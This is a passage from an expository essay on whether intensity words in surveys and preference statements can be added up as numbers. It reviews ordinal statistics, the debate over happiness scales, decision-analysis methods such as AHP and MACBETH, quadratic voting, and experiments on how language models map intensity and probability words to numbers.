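| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 6 | Y |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 5 | 4 | X |

Equal steps give a tie. Stretching the top of the scale favours Y, and compressing it favours X. If *l*, *m* and *s* are the codes for the three words, then

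mean of X − mean of Y = ½(*m* − *l*) − ½(*s* − *m*).

The halves come from the groups' cumulative shares, which are the shares of people at or below each answer. Half of Y answered "slightly" and nobody in X did, so X is ahead on the lower step. Everyone in X answered "moderately" or lower but only half of Y did, so Y is ahead on the upper step. The two cumulative distributions therefore cross, and which group has the higher average depends on which step the coding makes larger.

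If one person in group Z answers "moderately" and the other "strongly", Z's cumulative share at every answer is the same as the other groups' or smaller. This is called stochastic dominance, and it means that Z has the higher average under every increasing coding. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) prove in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that recoding the answers cannot reverse a difference between groups if the cumulative shares all differ in the same direction. They also prove that some recoding can reverse it if the shares don't.

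American happiness surveys from 1973 to 2006 provide a real example of crossing. In years when national income per person was higher, fewer people said they were "not too happy", but fewer also said they were "very happy". When the answers are coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness was slightly lower in richer years. Kaiser and Vendrik calculate that the average would have been higher in those years if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" was more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". However, no coding makes the increase statistically significant.

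### Thresholds instead of equal steps

Ordinal regression avoids giving the answers numbers. In a common version, the ordered probit model, each answer reflects an unobserved feeling that can take any value. People say "slightly" if the feeling is below a first threshold, "moderately" if it is between the first and the second, and "strongly" if it is above the second. The feelings within a group follow a bell curve, the normal distribution. If the group's average feeling is μ, its standard deviation is 1 and the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, the share of people who say "moderately" is

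Φ(τ₂ − μ) − Φ(τ₁ − μ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Researchers can estimate the thresholds from the share of people who choose each answer. In an example from Syiem and Velloso, 10% of people choose the lowest answer and 15% the next. The first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of a standard bell curve lies below that point. The second is at −0.67, because 25%, the share for the two answers together, lies below it. To compare two groups, researchers keep the thresholds fixed and estimate how far one group's curve is shifted from the other's.

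The thresholds can be any distance apart, so the model doesn't need equal steps. It does assume that people have an underlying feeling of the kind described, that these feelings follow a distribution of a particular shape, and that everyone uses the same thresholds. The standard version also assumes that feelings vary equally within each group, though researchers can relax that assumption.

Unequal variation can badly mislead anyone who averages codes. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1, and one group's feelings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the codes 1, 2 and 3, its average answer is 1.66. A second group's feelings have a standard deviation of 2:

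| Second group's average feeling | Its average answer | Error from comparing it with 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same) | 1.81 | False alarm |
| −0.2 (weaker) | 1.73 | Reversed effect |
| −0.4 (weaker still) | 1.66 | Missed difference |

Recoding the answers would not prevent the false alarm. Half of each group says "slightly", and more of the second group says "strongly", so the second group has the higher average under any coding that gives stronger words higher numbers. An ordered probit model with a separate standard deviation for each group would get all three comparisons right if the feelings follow bell curves.

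Syiem and Velloso credit Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke (2018) with showing that researchers make all three errors when they treat ordinal answers as interval data. Liddell and Kruschke also argued against treating averages over several items as interval data.

Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression to researchers in human-computer interaction. They examined 94 papers from the field's leading conference in 2024. Of 527 statistical tests on ordinal answers, 319 relied on the distances between answers. These included 154 non-parametric tests, which researchers often consider safe for ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for instance, subtracts one answer from another before ranking the differences. Only ten analyses used the models they recommend.

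Their reanalysis of a virtual reality experiment is less persuasive. The original researchers had compared average ratings and found no significant differences in workload between four ways of learning a puzzle. Ordinal regression suggested that people who watched an avatar of themselves found the task less physically demanding and more stressful than people who practised it. But with three comparisons for each of nine ratings, chance alone would produce about one such result. For a question about how useful the training was, the estimated thresholds were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.90 apart, so treating the answers as equally spaced would have been a reasonable approximation.

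### Bond and Lang's challenge

Ordinal regression still relies on an assumed distribution of feelings. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that survey answers cannot show which distribution is right. Stretching the upper part of the scale of feelings, and moving the thresholds with it, leaves everyone's answer the same but may change the order of the groups' averages. Because the data fit both scales equally well, they do not identify which group is happier on average.

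When two groups' feelings follow bell curves with different spreads, the cumulative curves always cross. Bond and Lang (2014) prove in a working paper that some increasing transformation of the feelings will then reverse which group has the higher average. Only exactly equal spreads would rule this out, and no sample can establish exact equality.

One such transformation replaces each feeling *u* with *e*^(*cu*), where *c* is positive. This turns a bell curve into a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, as incomes do. A group with average μ and standard deviation σ then has a new average of

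*e*^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2).

A wider spread raises this average. If group 1 has the higher average on the original scale and group 2 has the wider spread, the two groups tie when

*c* = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²),

and group 2 is ahead for any larger *c*. If the same group has both the higher average and the wider spread, a similar transformation with a long lower tail reverses the order.

The Moving to Opportunity experiment shows how this works. It offered some families in American public housing vouchers to move to areas with less poverty. Years later, researchers compared the happiness of people who had moved with that of similar people in a control group:

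| | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 26.2% | 56.4% | 17.4% |
| Control group | 24.2% | 47.0% | 28.8% |

The movers' answers dominate, so the movers are happier on average under any coding that gives happier answers higher numbers. Bond and Lang (2018) nevertheless reverse the result in the article's empirical appendix. If feelings follow bell curves with thresholds at 0 and 1, the movers average 0.60 and the control group 0.44, but the control group's feelings are more spread out. A lognormal transformation with *c* above 1.33 then puts the control group ahead. The reversal depends entirely on differences among people who all answered "very happy", where the control group's fitted curve has a longer upper tail, as if a few people had been ecstatic in their old neighbourhoods.

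The appendix covers nine areas of happiness research. Bond and Lang compare the skew that each reversal requires with the skew of American incomes and wealth:

| Finding if feelings follow bell curves | Finding if feelings are skewed | Skew needed |
|---|---|---|
| Americans are no happier in richer years | They are happier | Less than incomes |
| Happiness is U-shaped over life in most of 12 European countries | It falls with age in some of them, such as Italy | About the same as wealth |
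| Unemployment lowers happiness 1.7 times as much as inflation | Both lower it equally | Less than incomes |
| Nigeria is in the top half of 59 countries | It is first or last, depending on the direction of the skew | About the same as wealth |
| Moving to a less poor area raises happiness | It lowers happiness | Less than incomes |
| Married people are happier than single people | They are less happy | Men: less than incomes; women: far more than wealth |
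| People with children are less happy | They are happier | About the same as wealth |
| American women have become less happy relative to men | They have become happier | Far more than wealth |
| Disability lowers happiness | It raises happiness | Far more than wealth |

Bond and Lang call the transformations plausible in their 2019 abstract, but the transformations range from mild to extreme. Bond and Lang themselves find it easy to believe that disability lowers average happiness on a broad range of scales.

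They also tested whether different groups use the same thresholds, which they could do only for questions with at least four possible answers. They rejected the assumption that groups do so every time. For example, people seemed to have lower standards for calling themselves satisfied in years when they were disabled, so similar answers could hide a real loss of happiness. Choosing better numbers for the answers would not solve this problem, because it lies in how people turn their feelings into answers.

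### How uneven the steps are likely to be

Kaiser and Vendrik call a reversal "highly speculative" when all the cumulative shares differ in the same direction, because it then depends on unobserved differences among people who gave the same answer. This objection applies to the Moving to Opportunity result. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide some evidence that such differences are usually harmless, which the objection itself doesn't show. They asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to say where they were within the chosen category. Using the finer answers hardly changed how satisfaction related to income, age or unemployment.

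Reversing a result can also require assuming that people use the scale very strangely. On an 11-point scale, a transformation with *c* = 1 makes the top step more than 8,000 times as large as the bottom one. In German data, Kaiser and Vendrik could reverse the link between income and life satisfaction only if each step was 24 times as large as the one before. After they controlled for other characteristics, no recoding could reverse it.

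They are less confident about questions with only three answers. By matching American answers on a three-point scale to those on a ten-point scale, they estimated that the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" was 0.62 times as large as the step below it. The result about richer years would reverse if that ratio were 0.47, which they consider possible. A language-model mediator that receives the answers "slightly", "moderately" and "strongly" is also using a three-point scale.

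Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how evenly people use an 11-point scale in a survey of 1,268 people in Britain. They told half of them to treat the steps on a satisfaction scale as equal, and compared their answers with those of the other half. They compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the actual figures. They also asked people to show with sliders how large each step felt. To summarise the results, they used a measure of unevenness,

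*C* = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation of the steps),

which is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if the whole scale is a single jump. The four estimates were between 0.105 and 0.151, although the methods disagreed about which steps were larger. The researchers therefore call any coding with *C* up to 0.15 plausible, and one between 0.15 and 0.30 marginal.

They then repeated the analyses in 72 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the 28,513 estimates could change sign under at least one increasing coding, but only 18% could under a plausible one. Plausible codings almost never changed the sign of the statistically significant main results. The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. In one set of studies, unemployment lowered satisfaction 2.4 times as much, on average, as a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income raised it. Under plausible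 codings, this ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.3.

Surveys can often show which of two groups is more satisfied without assigning exact numbers to each answer. But anyone adding up intensity words to compare one strong preference with two moderate ones needs to know whether a strong preference counts more than twice as much as a moderate one.

Researchers can check whether people rate height in even steps because height has an agreed unit. Bond and Lang (2014) argue that happiness has no such unit, as if nobody could agree whether to measure height in centimetres or in their logarithm, and this leaves a gap in the evidence for even steps. Researchers can instead compare answers with behaviour. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) found that the chance of quitting a job or leaving a partner falls almost in a straight line as reported satisfaction rises. But this supports even steps only if the chance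 of leaving is proportional to dissatisfaction, and Bond and Lang warn that a different outcome might produce a different scale.

### Why people might use a scale in the same way

*A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020) gives a reason to expect even steps. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Plant treats answering a survey as a cooperative conversation in which people want to be understood. Respondents can't agree in advance on how to use the scale, so each looks for a focal point, a solution they expect others to choose too. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, strangers who have to meet in New York without communicating choose noon at Grand Central Station. Plant suggests that people treat the ends of a 0-to-10 scale as the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice, and space the numbers between them evenly because familiar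 scales such as weight and height have even steps.

If Plant is right, people's answers have comparable units and comparable levels, so a mediator could add them up. But the argument applies better to numbered scales than to adverbs in a chat, which have no visible ends or even spacing for people to settle on. It also depends on people wanting to inform the listener, and someone in a dispute may care more about winning.

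Many researchers rely on a simpler argument, that in large samples people who overstate their feelings offset those who understate them. Plant accepts this only in part. Random differences between people cancel out, but uneven steps that everyone shares and systematic differences between cultures do not.

### From thousands of answers to three

A mediator with three participants can't rely on averaging to cancel the differences in how they use words. If people's use of words varies independently, the typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The error is 1% of a single person's with 10,000 respondents, but 58% with three.

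Norman's defence of parametric tests doesn't help a mediator either. Researchers use significance tests to judge whether a result from a sample is likely to hold in a larger population, but the three people in a mediation are the whole population. Three answers are also too few to estimate the thresholds that ordinal regression needs. A mediator could borrow thresholds from a large survey, but these would describe how the survey's respondents used the words, and the participants might use them differently.

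Stochastic dominance, however, works for any number of people. To apply it to sums, the mediator counts how many people support each option at each strength or above:

| | At least slightly | At least moderately | Strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one "strongly" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: two "moderately" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: one "strongly" and one "slightly" | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If one person strongly prefers A and two moderately prefer B, A has more strong support and B has more moderate support, so the winner depends on the numbers assigned to those words. If B's supporters had instead said "strongly" and "slightly", B would have at least as many supporters as A at every level of strength. B would then win under any coding that gives stronger words larger positive numbers, and the mediator could recommend B without choosing a coding.

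When the counts cross, a mediator can use Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, *C*, to see how uneven the steps between words must be to change the winner. With indifference coded as 0 and the words as 1, 2 and 3, B wins by 4 to 3. The least uneven coding that produces a tie is 0, 1, 2 and 4. How safe B's win looks depends on which of their two formulas the mediator applies to that coding. The standard one gives a *C* of 0.25, which is in the marginal range, so the win looks fairly safe. The adjusted one, which they propose for comparing scales of different lengths, gives about 0.05, well within the plausible range, so the win looks less safe. The benchmarks for both ranges come from 11-point scales, so a mediator can't use them to determine how unevenly three adverbs are spaced.

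Both the counts and the measure of unevenness assume that all three people use the words in the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur make the same assumption about survey respondents, despite Bond and Lang's tests. Unlike most survey researchers, though, a mediator can ask each person what they meant.

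## Methods that try to earn a numerical scale

A mediator can ask people what they meant by "strongly" and get more information than another adverb would give. Decision analysts, economists and political scientists have designed several kinds of follow-up question for this. Some keep the intensity words, and others ask people what they would give up.

| Method | What the person does | Main assumption | Possible check | What it compares |
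|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | Grades every pair of options in words | Each word stands for one fixed ratio | Do the ratios multiply correctly? | One person's options |
| MACBETH | Grades every gap in words, then confirms a scale | A stronger word means a larger gap | Do any numbers fit all the words? | One person's gaps |
| Lotteries | Chooses between a certain option and a gamble | People weight outcomes by their probabilities | Do different gambles give the same numbers? | One person's gaps |
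| Willingness to pay | Names the most they would pay for the better option | Every dollar is worth the same to that person | Do the amounts add up, and do people really pay? | One person's gaps; different people's payments |
| Quadratic voting | Spends a fixed budget of credits on votes | People buy votes in proportion to their gaps | Do the votes predict costly behaviour? | One person's gaps; different people's shares of a budget |
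| Anchoring vignettes | Rates fictional cases as well as their own | People use words the same way for both | Do people rank the cases alike? | The order of different people's levels |

### Fixed ratios in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Thomas Saaty introduced the Analytic Hierarchy Process in 1977 to help people choose between options that differ in several ways. In *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, Saaty (2013) gives the example of a family choosing between three houses. The family compares eight criteria, such as size and financing, in pairs, and then compares the houses in pairs on each criterion. A fixed table converts "moderately" to 3, "strongly" to 5, "very strongly" to 7 and "extremely" to 9, with even numbers for judgments in between.

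The method treats each number as a ratio, so if a buyer strongly prefers a refund to a repair, it counts the refund as five times as good. But a strength grade describes a gap, and a gap doesn't determine a ratio. Options worth 5 and 1 are as far apart as options worth 105 and 101, but the first ratio is 5 and the second is about 1.04. "Five times as good" also makes sense only on a scale with a true zero.

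Comparing every pair produces more judgments than the method needs, and the extra ones allow a check. In Saaty's example, someone who prefers spring to summer by 2 and summer to winter by 3 should prefer spring to winter by 6. Suppose the buyer strongly prefers the refund to the repair (5), moderately prefers the repair to store credit (3) and very strongly prefers the refund to the credit (7). Consistency would require 5 × 3 = 15, which is off the scale, so the method looks for compromise weights *w* that satisfy

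*Aw* = λ*w*,

where *A* is the table of ratios and λ is the largest number for which this is possible. With three options, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of that option's ratios. The refund gets 0.73, the repair 0.19 and the credit 0.08. Perfectly consistent judgments would make λ equal to the number of options. Here it is 3.06, close enough to pass Saaty's usual test.

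People can pass this test and still exaggerate. If someone's true ratios are 2, 2 and 4 but they report the squares, 4, 4 and 16, their answers remain perfectly consistent. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri, in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, write the general problem as

*a*ᵢⱼ = *W*⁻¹(*w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ) · *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the stated ratio, *e*ᵢⱼ is a random error and *W* describes how a person's stated proportions relate to numerical ratios. Saaty's method leaves out *W*. In an experiment on estimating ratios, Bernasconi and colleagues found that inconsistencies came mainly from *W*, so averaging away random errors would not remove them.

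People asked to judge ratios may be judging intervals instead. *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?* (Veit, 1991) describes research in which people judged both the ratios and the intervals between the same stimuli. The two sets of answers had a nearly exponential relationship, as one would expect if people judged the interval both times and used larger numbers when asked for a ratio. If so, the logarithms of Saaty's numbers would describe the intervals, and a strong preference would be about 1.5 times as large as a moderate one.

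### Whether people mean those ratios

Huizingh and Vrolijk (1996), in *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, asked 180 Dutch students to compare rooms to rent. About half gave numbers, and the rest used words that the researchers converted to numbers with Saaty's table. The words produced a wider spread between the best and worst levels of all five criteria. For location, the spread was 0.59 with words and 0.50 with numbers. They conclude that the table overstates preferences and that, for most people, "moderately" should count for less than 3.

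The overstatement made little difference to the recommendations. When students divided 100 points among four rooms, the method correctly predicted the favourite of 53% of those who had used numbers and 47% of those who had used words. When they rated 25 rooms, the figures were 49% and 51%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Exaggerating all of one person's gaps often leaves the same option on top, but it can change the winner when a mediator combines several people's preferences.

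In *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons*, Cavallo and Ishizaka (2022) tested the words on distances, which have known ratios. Architecture students in Naples saw how far various cities were from Naples and described in words how much farther one was than another. The researchers discarded 14 of 66 surveys because of mistakes or inconsistencies and compared the rest with eight scales. Saaty's scale was not the best match for any student. On average, its ratios were wrong by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8, depending on the set of cities. An "inverse linear" scale fitted best overall, with ratios wrong by an average factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

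| | Moderate | Strong | Very strong | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saaty's scale | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Inverse linear scale | 1.29 | 1.8 | 3 | 9 |

With the inverse linear scale, the buyer's weights become 0.53, 0.27 and 0.19. Two repairs are then worth slightly more than one refund, whereas on Saaty's scale a refund is worth almost four repairs.

The choice of scale also matters for groups. Users of the method often combine people's ratios with a geometric mean. If one person strongly prefers A to B and two moderately prefer B, Saaty's scale gives

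∛(5 × ⅓ × ⅓) ≈ 0.82.

This is below 1, so B wins. In general, A wins only if the number for "strongly" is larger than the square of the number for "moderately". On the inverse linear scale, the number for "strongly" is 1.8 and the square of the number for "moderately" is about 1.65, so A wins.

The Naples experiment was somewhat biased towards small numbers. In one set of cities, the farthest was only about twice as far away as the nearest, so a student who called any of those differences "weak" was bound to contradict Saaty's 3. But this also suggests that people fit the words to the range they are given. Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, likewise found that the words' meanings varied between people and with the set of things they were comparing, which no fixed table can allow for.

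In *Mapping verbal AHP scale to numerical scale for cloud computing strategy selection*, Meesariganda and Ishizaka instead choose a scale for each person based on how that person uses the words to compare things of known size. This works only if people use the words in the same way for preferences. Another solution would be to tell everyone that "moderately" means three times as much, but Huizingh and Vrolijk point out that people would then be using a numerical scale with verbal labels. That might be an advantage for a mediator, because the participants would at least know which number each word stood for.

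Saaty defends the whole numbers with the Weber–Fechner law, an account of perception. People notice a change only when a stimulus grows by a certain percentage, so the noticeable levels are *s*₀α, *s*₀α², *s*₀α³ and so on. If the response depends on the logarithm of the stimulus, it grows in equal steps, and dividing each response by the first gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. But this derivation assumes that responses form a ratio scale, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't justify matching "strongly" with the fifth step.

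Other defenders point to cases where the answer is known. Comparion's *The Challenge of Quantifying Judgment*, a guide for users of the method's software, calls the results "truly amazing" when people use the words to compare the areas of shapes. Comparing every pair probably helps, since some errors cancel out. But the guide also warns that the ratios may not match a decision-maker's feelings in other cases, and feelings are much harder to check than areas.

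### MACBETH's inequalities

Bana e Costa and Vansnick object that Saaty's weights can contradict the order of a person's own judgments. Someone may prefer *a* to *b* more strongly than *c* to *d*, yet the calculated ratio between *a* and *b* may be smaller than the ratio between *c* and *d*, even when other weights would fit every comparison. Their own method, MACBETH, requires only qualitative judgments about differences in value, as *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) explains. It does not give each word a fixed ratio.

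In MACBETH, the person grades each gap as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. The method turns these grades into inequalities, so that any "strong" gap must be larger than any "moderate" one. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving such systems, then shows whether any set of numbers satisfies them all. If none does, the person has to revise some of the judgments.

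Suppose the buyer calls the gap between refund and repair strong, the gap between repair and store credit weak, and the gap between refund and credit very strong. If *x* and *y* are the first two gaps, the third is *x* + *y*, and the words require

*x* + *y* > *x* > *y* > 0.

With the credit at 0 and the refund at 100, the repair can score anywhere between 0 and 50. If the buyer had called the gap between refund and credit only "moderate", *x* + *y* would have to be smaller than *x*, and the program would have no solution.

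MACBETH nevertheless suggests a single scale. It numbers the grades from 1 to 6, requires gaps to differ by at least as much as their grades, and chooses the shortest scale that satisfies this rule. A weak gap must be at least 2 and a strong one at least 4, so the credit gets 0, the repair 2 and the refund 6. On a scale from 0 to 100, the repair is at 33. This number comes from the even numbering of the grades, and 10 or 45 would fit the buyer's words just as well.

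The buyer then examines the scale and can move the repair anywhere in the permitted range. The faulty lamps give the buyer a concrete way to judge whether one gap is exactly twice another, which is hard to do in the abstract. A buyer who would rather have three repairs than one refund and two credits values each repair at more than 33. A buyer who accepts the number on the screen provides much weaker evidence, because people tend to stay close to a suggested figure.

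The confirmed scale covers only one person, and anyone's scale can run from 0 to 100 no matter how much they care. A group can use MACBETH by agreeing on each judgment, but its members then have to settle their differences before they get any numbers.

### Choices between gambles

Lotteries replace the adverb with a choice. The mediator offers the buyer either a certain repair or a gamble that gives a refund with probability *p* and store credit otherwise, and varies *p* until the buyer is indifferent. With the refund at 1 and the credit at 0,

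*u*(repair) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

A buyer who is indifferent when *p* is 0.4 therefore values the repair at 0.4. The adverbs alone allowed any value between 0 and 0.5.

This calculation assumes that a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. The economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that many people violate this rule, often because they put extra value on certainty. A mediator can test the assumption by halving the chances of the repair and the refund. If it holds, the buyer should also be indifferent between a 50% chance of a repair and a 20% chance of a refund, with store credit otherwise in both cases. If the buyer now prefers the chance of a refund, the 0.4 partly reflected the appeal of a guaranteed repair.

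Even perfectly consistent answers reflect the buyer's attitude to risk, and they don't show whose preference is stronger.

### Paying for the difference

Money already gives everyone a common unit. Suppose the person who prefers A would pay up to $90 to get it instead of B, and the two who prefer B would pay up to $40 each. A is ahead by $90 to $80. One person's amounts measure the strength of their preferences if every dollar is worth the same to them. A mediator can partly check this, because someone who would pay $30 to move from *c* to *b* and another $60 to move from *b* to *a* should be willing to pay $90 to move from *c* to *a*.

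A dollar can be worth more to one person than to another. If λᵢ is the utility that person *i* gets from an extra dollar, A has the larger total utility only when

90λ₁ > 40λ₂ + 40λ₃.

If the first person is rich and values a dollar half as much as the others do, the $90 counts the same as $45 from one of the others, and B has the larger total.

Actual payments can avoid this problem. The first person could pay the other two $42 each to accept A. The $84 total is less than A is worth to the first person, and the other two get more than they lose. Everyone is better off than under B, and nobody has had to compare their welfare. But this justification doesn't apply if a mediator adds up the amounts and chooses A without arranging any payments.

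People also tend to name larger amounts when they don't have to pay. In a review of 28 studies, Murphy and colleagues (2005) found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35. If everyone exaggerated by that factor, A would still win. If only the first person did, their real amount would be $67, and A would lose to the $80 for the other option.

### Willingness to pay as training data

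In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use willingness to pay to train language models. Developers usually record which of two responses to a prompt people prefer, and train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no procedure using only these records can always select the best model.

Their proof compares two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Suppose one prompt concerns medicine and the other style. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another cares more about style, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. They therefore supply identical data, so any procedure will choose the same model for both developers and be wrong for one of them.

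A mediator that knows only which option each person prefers has the same problem, with people in place of prompts. But the proof covers only comparisons within a single prompt. If the developers had compared whole models, their answers would have differed. A plain choice can reveal relative strength if it involves a trade-off, such as one between three repairs and a refund plus two credits.

Whitfill and Slocum hired five people to say how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. In one experiment, they asked people which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. A method trained on these amounts matched people's overall preference in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method trained on plain choices.

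In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a small chatbot both ways. The two versions produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without). When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payments helped the chatbot prioritise larger improvements, though it did worse on style.

These results support asking about strength, but they don't show that the amounts form an accurate scale. Nobody actually paid, and agreement among the five people was only about 67% on a small shared set. Some judgments used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. The researchers also divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in how much people care overall. This suits their aim of serving one developer's preferences, and they say explicitly that they are not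 combining the preferences of different people, which a mediator has to do.

### Spending a budget of votes

Quadratic voting gives everyone the same number of "voice credits" to spend on several issues. One vote on an issue costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and *v* votes cost *v*². Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people have a reason to spread their credits and to buy more votes where they care more. If every vote has the same chance of mattering, a person with budget *B* and gaps *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ on *n* issues does best to buy

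*v*ₖ = *g*ₖ√*B* / √(*g*₁² + … + *g*ₙ²)

votes on issue *k*. Someone who cares twice as much about one issue as another should therefore buy twice as many votes on it.

Equal budgets hide differences in how much people care overall. With 100 credits, someone whose gaps on two issues are 6 and 8 buys 6 and 8 votes. Someone whose gaps are 3 and 4 buys the same numbers, despite caring half as much about each issue. When each issue has two possible outcomes, equal budgets give everyone's utilities the same variance across all combinations of outcomes, which is the normalisation that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour. With only one issue, everybody can spend the whole budget on it, and the result is a majority vote. Quadratic voting therefore can't help with a single choice between A and B, but it could help a group with many decisions to make.

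In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to a quadratic voting survey or a Likert survey, and concluded that quadratic voting gave a clearer picture of the people with the most intense preferences. A Likert survey lets people "strongly agree" with everything, while quadratic voting makes them ration strong answers. But rationing would spread answers out even if it didn't make them more accurate, so comparisons with behaviour are more convincing evidence.

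Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *"I can show what I really like."*, made such comparisons in two online experiments, one of which measured participants' donations to charities working on the issues in the survey. Quadratic voting matched people's behaviour better than Likert items did, provided that participants had enough credits. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, in *Who Cares?*, also found that quadratic voting was better than Likert items at identifying Americans who cared enough about an issue to act on it. But donations are an imperfect measure of how much people care about an issue, because they also depend on how much good people think a charity does.

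### Correcting for different uses of a word

Trade-off methods avoid the problem that people use words differently, while anchoring vignettes try to correct for it. King and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated how much say fictional people had, based on short descriptions, or vignettes. In the raw answers, people in China reported having more say than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each person had rated the vignettes.

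A mediator could describe someone who would lose a $200 deposit if a meeting moved to a later date, and ask each participant how strongly that person would prefer the earlier date. Suppose two participants both say they "strongly" prefer their own option, but one calls the fictional person's preference "moderate" and the other calls it "strong". The first participant's own preference is then stronger than the fictional person's, and the second's is about the same.

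This correction assumes that each participant uses the words in the same way for themselves and for the fictional person, and that all participants picture the same strength of preference when they read the description. The second assumption is doubtful here, because a rich participant may think that losing $200 hardly matters. The mediator can check whether participants rank several vignettes in the same order, but participants could agree on the order and still imagine different strengths.

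In its simplest form, the method records only whether a person's own answer is below, equal to or above each vignette. So it could show that the person who prefers A has a stronger preference than either supporter of B, but not how much stronger.

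## Experiments on how language models turn words into numbers

Trade-offs, voting budgets and vignettes all require people to answer extra questions. A language model can instead convert a person's words directly into numbers, and developers have already built software that does this. In *LAPPI* (2025), a user describes their preferences, a language model gives each item on a list a numerical value, and an optimisation program finds the best plan. *ParetoChat* (2026) presents a system that turns "qualitative preferences" into the settings that optimisation programs need.

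Saying that a language model turns words into amounts can mean that it writes a number, that its choices fit fixed numbers, or that its network contains a graded quantity. Most of the evidence is about the numbers models write.

### Numbers for intensity words

Tabach's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, comes closest to a direct test. The model had to decide how architects should divide their time between three tasks. The instruction used one of ten words, such as "slightly" or "drastically", to say how much more time they should spend on innovation. Tabach repeated each version 30 times at each of two temperatures, settings that control how random a model's answers are. Including a second set of prompts and a few controls, there were 6,620 runs.

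These are the median shares of time at temperature 0, the less random setting:

| Words | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 0.45 |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 0.50 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| drastically, dramatically | 0.70 |

The ten words produced only five different medians. Their rank correlation with the order Tabach had assumed was 0.845, so the model roughly separated weak words from strong ones but merged many finer distinctions. It also put "moderately" below "slightly". Tabach suggests that "moderately" may have worked as advice to show restraint. A mediator that used these numbers would give a moderate preference less weight than a slight one.

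The experiment had no version without an intensity word, so the model may output 0.50 for any request for an increase. It also had no human participants, and people might treat "slightly" and "marginally" alike too. Tabach plans a survey to find out.

In the second set of prompts, the instruction also stated the starting share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. The starting share accounted for 0.782 of the variance in the ranks of the answers, and the word for 0.079. These figures come from separate tests, so they are not parts of one total. They also understate the word's importance, because each answer was the new share rather than the increase. If "slightly" always added 5 points and "drastically" always added 20, the starting share would still explain most of the variation in the answers.

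The sizes of the increases are better evidence that context changed the words' force. When innovation started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced shares about 40 points higher than the weaker words did. At 50%, the difference was 5 points. At 75%, all ten words produced a median of 80%, although "drastically" could have added much more. When the starting share was 25% or less, the word explained more of the variance in ranks than the starting share did (65.3% against 12.5%), but Tabach chose this cut-off after seeing the results.

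At 89%, "slightly" and the other weak words still produced small increases, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never changed the answer at temperature 0. "Dramatically" changed it in only one run out of 30, while "drastically", which most people would consider a synonym, changed it in 28, usually to about 91%. The higher temperature made the answers more varied, but these patterns remained.

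Tabach used intensity words to grade instructions, not preferences, but the results still give a reason to doubt that a model assigns an intensity word the same amount in every conversation.

### Probability words

Researchers have tested more models on words such as "likely", which have the advantage of an agreed scale. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to place 11 probability words and phrases between 0 and 100, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

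The models put the words in the same order as people did, and almost exactly matched the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other words higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", the word people disagree about most, which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

The models' values for "likely" and "unlikely" were closer to exact opposites than people's were. Exact opposites would add up to 100, but people's values fell 15 points short and the models' only about 4. A model's numbers may therefore not reflect irregularities in how people use the words.

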